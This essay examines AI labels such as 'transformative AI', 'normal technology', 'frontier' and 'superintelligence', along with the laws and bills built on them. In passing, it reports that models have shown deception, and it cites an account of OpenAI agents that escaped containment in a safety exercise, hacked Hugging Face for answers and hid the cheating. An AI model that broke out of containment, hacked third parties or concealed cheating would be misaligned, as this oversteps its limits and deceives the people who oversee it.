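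A drawback of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lower bar is that "transformative AI" now refers to changes of very different sizes. Karnofsky's use of the term belongs on the top level of their scale. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity believes in transformative AI by their definition but, on most readings, not by Karnofsky's.

### Who has to use it

AI can become transformative in Karnofsky's main sense only if employers, hospitals, armies and ordinary people use it and reorganize around it, however good a laboratory's models are. A forecast of transformative AI by 2036 therefore combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how quickly people and institutions will respond. A reader who sees only the date can't tell which guess it mostly depends on.

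Karnofsky dealt with this by writing his jobs condition in terms of what AI *could* do. He noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the original. This assumes that AI able to do most jobs would probably be widely adopted. The assumption may be right, since a machine that does most jobs for the same cost would find buyers, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute it.

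Other writers loosened the link to adoption further. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily expect the full effects by 2036, only a decent chance that they would be more or less locked in by then. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included the word "potential" in the definitions of all three levels, because nobody can be sure in advance what a system will do to society. These qualifications make the label usable before the event, when a funder or a government needs it. They also make predictions that use the label much harder to refute, because if the economy is growing at an ordinary rate in 2036, a defender can still say that the transformation is locked in and hasn't shown up yet.

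### "We Must Act Now"

Ten years after Karnofsky's announcement, economists used the term in a public appeal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced on July 13 that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed a statement organized by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Two days later, the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

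The first three of the statement's four sentences are a forecast. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster, and that it "could" bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. In the fourth sentence, they declare that policymakers, economists and the people who run technology companies "must act now". They want these people to understand how transformative AI would affect the economy, and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make AI complement human workers and benefit society. The label "transformative AI" appears only in this last sentence, which does not contain "may" or "could".

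The statement is nearly unfalsifiable as a forecast, because ten years of modest growth would be consistent with "could". It also leaves room for a good deal of disagreement. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, as the newsletter Platformer recalled in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios attributes the broad support to the organizers keeping the text "tight and vague". Even Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has long doubted large claims about AI and productivity, signed it.

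John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution granted that AI might have big effects and that it could have risks, but he ridiculed the idea that policymakers should therefore act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and he thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His view is consistent with the statement's first three sentences. He rejected the unstated premise that links the statement's forecast to its call for action, which is that acting early on poor information does less harm than acting late. Korinek supplied that premise in the press release. He said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

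The call has two parts, to understand and to build, and they need different amounts of support. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the statement as a demand for the means to see clearly, rather than a policy platform or a set of predictions. That description fits the first part well. The title quotes Cunningham's remark in the press release. Uncertainty is an excellent reason to do more research, and hardly anyone objects to that. It is a weaker reason to start building, which is what Cochrane was complaining about.

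The choice of direction for AI is also a value judgment. Acemoglu argues that the industry's pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work, so he wants AI redirected to help workers. Someone who would be delighted to see machines do all the work, provided everyone shared the proceeds, could accept the entire forecast and still prefer a different direction.

Even descriptions of the present are unsettled, for the same reason that dates for transformative AI are. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of which jobs are "exposed" to AI. Some track what workers do with chatbots, while others estimate what AI could do in theory and give systematically higher results. Telemarketers, tax preparers and writers are the workers people most want to warn, and the measures disagree most about them.

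### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on adoption, which impact-based definitions leave vague. Their essay gives separate arguments for its description, its prediction and its prescription.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can control. They think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to worry about and prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have become powerful by using tools, and they can use AI too, so Narayanan and Kapoor would compare an advanced machine with a person equipped with other machines. Control, in their view, includes audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program access only to what its task requires. It doesn't mean checking every action or trusting the model's good intentions. Part of this description is about future systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading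 models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem", which people who fear superintelligence deny.

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. It divides progress into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Then individuals have to adopt the products, and organizations have to change how they work. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electric motors showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electricity until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

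Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the real world to slow down product development wherever mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't put unsafe cars on the roads to collect data.

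*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* offers more mixed evidence about chatbots than it suggests. It reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports the guide's distinction between models and products, since better product design made the difference. But it also shows that a single product launch can remove a barrier to adoption.

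Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow transformation as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They commit themselves further on two points, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are proper predictions that later events could refute, though Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the wording still needs some care.

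"AI as Normal Technology" recommends avoiding drastic intervention and making society resilient, which means able to absorb harm and recover from it. It calls for early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defenses against hackers, and support for institutions such as the free press. It rejects "nonproliferation", the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI, arguing that the policy concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on one line of defense.

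### The argument in the middle

Slow change doesn't by itself justify light regulation, and could equally be a reason to regulate heavily, since there would be time to do it properly. Narayanan and Kapoor first connect slow change to light regulation with the causal claim that benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Regulators, employers and users therefore get many chances to intervene, and how fast the models improve matters less.

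The step from description to recommendation also depends on values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that people with very different values could accept. They also want policies to be robust, meaning that they still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

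They need these principles because they won't multiply the size of an outcome by its probability, as Karnofsky did. They argue that an insurer can price a policy from past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has past cases or calculable odds from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Karnofsky admitted that his 10% rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations". That is a fair reason to distrust the number, although a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to act as if the risk were large or small.

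Robustness is the most attractive of these principles and also the most awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They admit that encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run, would help if AI is a normal technology but might unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. They claim that three of their four groups of resilience policies will cause no regrets whatever happens, but don't claim this for the fourth. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at one in ten could apply Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness test and oppose open models.

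The journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of the thesis, agreeing that AI's effects on work had been slow, since growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that looked vulnerable. But he rejected the other half because he thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons made AI an "abnormal" technology and justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies could sell.

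Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They concede that their argument about jobs, which depends on slow adoption, doesn't extend to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to change its habits. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They think defenders can keep up if governments invest in resilience.

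They also call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and rivals catch up within months, so limits on access would delay them only briefly and governments would have to keep tightening the limits. This is a serious argument against Thompson, and hardly any of it depends on AI being slow, so someone who expects superhuman AI hackers next year could still find it convincing.

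Readers can easily skip these premises. For example, Aalborg University tells students on an AI policy course page that if AI is "normal", Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules, and that if AI is exceptional, the country may need entirely new institutions. The missing argument is in Parts I and IV of the essay, which the students are assigned to read.

### What "normal" turned out to mean

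A review in the legal journal Jotwell praised "AI as Normal Technology" as a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and predicted "constructive misinterpretation". Readers did misinterpret the phrase, and in a September 2025 guide Narayanan and Kapoor wished for the plainer title "AI as Technology" and explained that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They pointed out that few people had foreseen chatbot companions or "AI psychosis", while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. They meant only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies with many uses, not that some technologies are normal and others abnormal.

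They went on to call this "a very weak claim" that strikes many readers as "almost tautological". In their view, anyone who accepts that a long chain of causes connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society already subscribes to the thesis. That is too modest, because a near-tautology can't give a government a reason to reject nonproliferation. Thompson accepts much of the causal chain but wants the opposite policy. The recommendations depend on the stronger claims about control, misuse and freedom.

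The guide also discusses what should count as evidence. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. They said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own design, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology itself. In a footnote, they were less sure, acknowledging that the whole thesis might be wrong and that self-improvement would make that more likely.

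In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) openly stated the doubt from the footnote. He defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This was a real change, because the guide had presented self-improvement as compatible with the framework. He kept most of his other views, including that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he wasn't "losing sleep" over the possibility.

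In the same talk he called AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution". The 2025 essay had opened by comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which belong on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level. The Industrial Revolution belongs on their top level, and Karnofsky chose it as his yardstick in 2016. So the best-known defender of "normal technology" now describes AI in almost the same words as the standard definition of transformative AI.

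In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a nonprofit called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Its four founding theses use the new vocabulary. The first is that advanced AI is "a transformative general-purpose technology". The second is that people and organizations will limit the pace of change more than progress in AI will. None of the four contains the word "normal", although the founders' newsletter is still called *AI as Normal Technology*.

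Kapoor and colleagues explain their position with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Those who take only the transformation seriously think that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. In their view, this group includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. Those who take only the bottlenecks seriously want to protect existing professions and rules. STABL belongs in the top right-hand corner, for people who take both seriously. The chart improves on a single line from normal to abnormal because it separates the size of the change from its speed. But "taking seriously" is a compliment, and nobody wants to be at the low end of either axis, so the wording makes the top right-hand corner look best before anyone has offered a reason.

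Kapoor and colleagues offer reasons, and medicine is their best example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic replies that drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. The founders of STABL agree with the skeptic about the trials and then ask how to make them faster. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy interventions. Now they say that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". The two positions are consistent, because the drastic measures they opposed were mostly restrictions on AI, whereas the changes they want are mostly to other institutions. The label "normal" is still odd for a view that calls for dramatic change.

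### Where the two labels part

As descriptions, "transformative AI" and "normal technology" are compatible. A technology can change society as much as the steam engine did, but over decades and through products, habits, laws and factory layouts. The first question on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk is how soon, rather than whether, AI's "transformative effects" will unfold.

The main remaining disagreement is about speed. The AI Futures Project complains that the public sees its members as the "AI will be fast" people and Narayanan and Kapoor as the "AI will be slow" people, then concedes that this is "pretty close". Its members expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make calculations about bottlenecks irrelevant. Neither label specifies a speed, since "normal" suggests slowness without strictly implying it and Karnofsky's definition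 of transformative AI gives the size of the transition but not its length. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left timing to later research, but noted that if AI had the effects of electricity in a much shorter time, employers might not find new uses for displaced workers soon enough.

The two sides also differ on policy, but their policies depend less on their expected timelines than people assume. Korinek wants new institutions because AI may leave only a few years to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions because slow ones hold back the benefits. An official who didn't know which of them was right about timing could start on much of the same work, and would have to choose between them only when somebody proposed restricting the models themselves.

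## Frontier models and superintelligence in law and politics

Anyone who wants to restrict AI models has to say which ones, and since 2023 lawmakers have mostly called them "frontier" models. "Frontier" has two easily confused meanings. "Superintelligence" has also recently become a political word. In September 2026, the American president used it to promote AI in the same week that two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

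### Two meanings of "frontier"

In its plainer sense, "frontier" describes how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses it for general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems", a definition taken from the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Under this definition, there would still be a frontier if every AI model were harmless. A model falls behind the frontier as soon as other companies build better ones. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but isn't one now, although its capabilities haven't declined.

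The other meaning of "frontier model" includes possible danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and escaping human control through deception.

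Anderljung and colleagues don't count a dangerous program as a frontier model if it is narrow, and they suggest covering such programs with more targeted rules. For example, researchers once used a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, and "could" is the most important word in the definition. The paper held that no model then on the market had capabilities this dangerous, so a definition limited to models known to have them would have covered nothing. It also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before anyone knew whether a model had them. It therefore called it "prudent" for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could qualify,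 and suggested identifying those models by how much computation went into training them. In practice, regulators would pick out the possibly dangerous models by looking for the most advanced ones.

This definition makes regulation seem to follow from classification. Many people would oppose government oversight of the most capable AI models, but oversight seems obviously right once those models are defined as ones that could pose severe risks to public safety. At one point Anderljung and colleagues describe the next generation of models as possibly having "advanced enough capabilities to warrant regulation", which comes close to putting the recommendation into the definition. The bridge premise is that a possible severe danger justifies burdening a developer before anyone has demonstrated the danger, which people accept for new medicines but not for new software.

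Much of *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for its premise that frontier models could endanger the public. The paper argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and that once a company has released a model, it is hard to prevent misuse or stop the capabilities from spreading. It also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a law. The risk is that other people will later switch between the two meanings of "frontier" and assume the premise without arguing for it. Someone can call a model "frontier" because it tops the rankings and then conclude that it endangers the public because frontier models do. Companies can also benefit from the ambiguity, because calling a model "frontier" lets them boast about it and sound responsible at the same time.

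### What the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, avoids this problem by keeping danger out of its definition of a frontier model. The definition covers any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The act deals with danger separately under the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

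New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, along with some cheaper models made by distillation (training one model on the output of another). It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law, which does not prohibit such deployment.

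The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act doesn't use the word "frontier", but it uses the relative meaning of that word under a name that implies danger. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The number is therefore only evidence that a model meets the definition, whereas in California a compute threshold is itself the definition.

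| Law | Which models and companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; larger developers also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Models above 10²⁶ operations; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |
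| EU AI Act | General-purpose models "with systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |

Members of Congress have begun to use this vocabulary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would define "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unlike a count of computing operations, the last definition depends on someone's judgment of what is acceptable.

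### A line through one family of models

A clerk can apply a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations without making any value judgments. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (word or piece of a word) it learns from. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers by six gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching Meta's published figure. Officials in the EU and California could agree on every fact about the model and still classify it differently. At that level of computation, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but in California it isn't a frontier model because its training took only 38% of the necessary computation.

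Llama 3.3, which Meta released that December, falls below both thresholds. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the same rule its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta advertised it as performing about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model at much lower cost. If that is roughly right, the EU's threshold separated two models that could do much the same things. The threshold is based on how much computation went into training, which is a decent guide to what a model can do but becomes less reliable as developers get better at training.

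President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. Schuett and colleagues point out that those requirements applied to systems "more advanced than any that exist today". The order's drafters presumably wanted to exempt existing models while covering their successors. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, which covered models already in use. Each threshold reflects a policy judgment about whether it is worse to regulate a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one. The $500 million revenue test also reflects a judgment. Low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer, but the paperwork would burden a small company more, so legislators exempted small companies from most of it.

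A threshold also doesn't determine what should happen to the models above it. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, whose main test was also 10²⁶ operations, plus a training cost above $100 million. He complained that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but imposed much lighter duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish plans and report problems. Newsom's complaint about size applied equally to both bills, so the duties probably mattered more to him than the category did.

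### The frontier as a metaphor

Some critics object to the word "frontier" however a law defines it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and cite Helfrich's 2024 article *The Harms of Terminology*, which argues for rejecting the term because it evokes conquest and progress. In American history, the frontier was the edge of settlement as the settlers saw it. The people who already lived on the other side had no reason to call it that. Settlers treated the land beyond as free for the taking and counted each advance of the frontier as progress. Someone who pictures AI this way may assume that the territory has no owners, that somebody is bound to claim it, and that regulators are in the way. Novelists whose books were used as training data might dispute the first assumption.

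This criticism is stronger for speeches than for statutes. SB 53 would apply to the same models if California had called them "Category A models", because the statute's definition determines which models it covers, whatever the word "frontier" suggests. A politician who talks about "keeping America on the frontier" offers no definition, so the audience has only the image of a frontier. Experiments would be needed to show how much such images change people's policy views.

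The main defense of the term is that law needs a short, checkable category, because a company has to know before it starts training whether a rule will apply to it. Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules give developers more certainty than general principles and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, which are more adaptable, and probably moving toward rules over time. But even a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" has to specify which systems count as frontier, or nobody will know who has to obey it.

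That is a good argument for having a category, but not for calling it "frontier". "High-compute model" is just as short and describes what California counts. It is also dull, which is an advantage in a legal definition but probably keeps it out of speeches.

### Trump renames AI

President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. American documents will also use the new name, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Trump described a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He rejected international supervision as a "globalist scheme" and, according to AFP's *Trump renames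 artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), compared warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change.

"Superintelligence" normally means a theoretical AI that goes beyond AGI. Trump applied it to all AI, including the chatbots people already use. This is close to what Stevenson called a persuasive definition, since it changes what the word refers to but keeps its impressive sound. It also makes it awkward to call for a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense, because in the government's new vocabulary that would mean a ban on all AI.

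Trump's argument contains a description (America is ahead), a prediction (the first to win will win everything) and a recommendation (speed up and refuse outside control). It needs at least two more premises. One is that losing to China would be worse than anything that might go wrong through haste. The other is that the winner will be able to control what it has built, because a country that couldn't would gain little from building it first. Trump assumes this second premise when he talks of "winning", and his opponents deny it.

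The name "artificial intelligence" was also branding. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recalls that John McCarthy chose it in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop, largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, then the dominant approach. Sinha thinks both Trump's boasts and the warnings about rogue machines rely on "broken metaphors" that distort law and policy, but the history doesn't show that these metaphors caused any particular bad law. Sinha's own description of a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" isn't neutral either, since it suggests that there isn't much to fear.

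### A bill to ban superintelligence

The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They had announced it on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The accompanying summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to have those abilities. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

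The first definition describes a level of ability that a harmless system could have. To justify a ban, the sponsors must also predict that people couldn't control such a system and judge that its benefits wouldn't be worth the risk. The second definition includes the danger, and hardly anyone needs persuading that a machine able to disempower humanity should be illegal. Because "superintelligence" refers to different systems under the two definitions, support for banning the second kind can easily be mistaken for support for banning the first.

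"Match or exceed" also set a very low threshold. Many writers use AGI to mean AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and on the loosest definitions such AI already existed. The wording seems to have changed within three weeks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced bill as covering a system that *beats* human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that the system must exceed human ability. This definition is much closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence and less likely to cover existing models.

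The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The EU uses the same threshold, but with far lighter consequences. Llama 3.1 405B, which was already more than two years old, would count as "advanced AI". People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The September 3 summary compared these sentences to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and described the penalty for companies as "the corporate death penalty".

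### Does the ban reach today's AI?

The broadest part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines these as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

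Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models that companies already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that most of the speedup came from the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but adds that "greatly" does not qualify "automate".

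A court might read "automate" more narrowly, as requiring a machine to do the whole job of research. That would weaken the objection for the first trait but not for the others. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. This would almost certainly count as hacking and deception, so Reason appears to be right about how far the text reaches.

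Whether this is a flaw depends on what the bill is for. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. Someone who believes that may welcome a ban on existing models. But a ban on models that companies already run is much more controversial than a ban on a theoretical superintelligence, and voters who know only the bill's title can't tell that it might do both. Casar stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, which is true but doesn't settle which existing models it would outlaw.

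In both the list of precursors and Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier AI, "could" extends the category from systems known to be dangerous to systems that might become dangerous or lead to something dangerous. That possibility is a decent reason to make a company run tests, because testing a harmless model wastes only some time and money. It is a much weaker reason to imprison someone, especially since, as Reason points out, the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A harsher consequence requires more justification from the bridge premise, and a definition that relies on "could" doesn't supply it.

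In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts that the United States needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, possibly lasting years. He opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Sanders's tweet about the proposal mentioned only a pause, which Marcus called a "defensible subset" of the proposal.

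After the November elections, Casar moved to a narrower target. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, and said a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the new Congress. This is an improvement because it targets an activity that people could look for, rather than a level of intelligence. But AI already helps with AI research, so legislators would have to decide how much help is too much. They won't find an answer in the existing bill, which Reason found mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

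### One word, four policies

Others besides Trump and Sanders use "superintelligence" to recommend something. The AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can delay it. According to Axios' *First look*, the group proposes delaying it until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government test for superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the testing program would have to assess systems that could "match or exceed human cognition across most domains", almost the same wording Sanders and Casar used in their first summary of a ban.

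| Who uses the word | What they want done | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Win the race without international control | The winner can control what it builds, and coming second is worse than hurrying |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban it permanently | No future safety method would make it worth the risk, and other countries can be persuaded to stop too |
| AI Futures Project | Delay it until 2040 | It will come eventually, and extra time will make it safer |
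| The 2025 Senate bill | Test for it | Tests can detect the danger early enough for somebody to act |

The dispute is partly verbal, because Trump is talking about AI in general, while the others mean something that goes well beyond it. But even if they all used the word in its usual sense, they would still want different policies, because they disagree about the premises in the last column. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the ban, stated his premise unusually clearly when he said that superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Someone more willing to take risks could accept the first statement and reject the second.

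The label evidently doesn't determine which policy a person supports. Trump opposed AI regulation before he started calling AI superintelligence, and the new word probably didn't change his mind. All four uses make the subject sound enormously important. Trump and Sanders both treat superintelligence as something that could decide the fate of nations, which is why Trump wants to get it first and Sanders wants to make it a crime. The word is much less useful to people who think that AI will spread slowly and that its effects will depend mostly on ordinary institutions, because they first have to explain why superintelligence may not arrive, or may matter less than its name suggests.

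## The case for taking the labels apart

Trump, Sanders and the AI Futures Project could argue about superintelligence for years without finding out where they disagree. If they dropped the word and stated their descriptions, predictions, recommendations and bridge premises separately, people could judge each part by the kind of evidence relevant to it. People can also argue openly about how much risk is worth running, and voters can reject the answer, though no test will settle that question.

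When one label covers several claims, people treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. Some new admirers of "normal technology" seem to have done this after GPT-5 disappointed them.

### Anemia and AGI

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wrote the classic defense of separating facts from values, *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961). He was answering critics who argued that social scientists could never be neutral because the words they use fuse fact and value. Nagel accepted that many descriptions that look purely factual contain value judgments, and that separating fact from value is often difficult and usually inconvenient. But he denied that it is impossible, and he thought his critics had confused two senses of "value judgment".

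Nagel's example is anemia. A physiologist who calls an animal anemic has to judge that it has too few red blood cells. The normal number varies with age and altitude, so she has to use some discretion, and in that sense she is making an evaluation. She makes a different sort of judgment if she adds that anemia is bad for animals. Nagel called the diagnosis "characterizing" and the second judgment "appraising". Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls the diagnosis "estimating". Estimating means judging how far something fits a standard, while appraising means endorsing the standard.

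Estimating doesn't commit anyone to appraising. The physiologist can diagnose anemia without deploring it, but she can't deplore an animal's anemia unless she thinks the animal is anemic. Hendrycks and colleagues were likewise estimating when they scored GPT-5 at 57% on their test for AGI, and a reader can accept that score whether she would welcome or dread a score of 100%. But someone who wants emergency powers because AGI has arrived must first estimate that it has.

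The hardest cases for Nagel are words like "cruel". He quotes a critic, whom Alexandrova identifies as Leo Strauss, who thought that a sociologist's description of the concentration camps would be "a bitter satire" if it avoided that word. Nagel replied that people who say "cruel" are usually describing and condemning at once, much as a physicist does when he calls a pump inefficient, and that anyone can still tell the description from the condemnation. His reply is more convincing for "inefficient" than for "cruel". Most AI labels are closer to "inefficient", since people who strongly disagree about AGI can often agree on a benchmark score.

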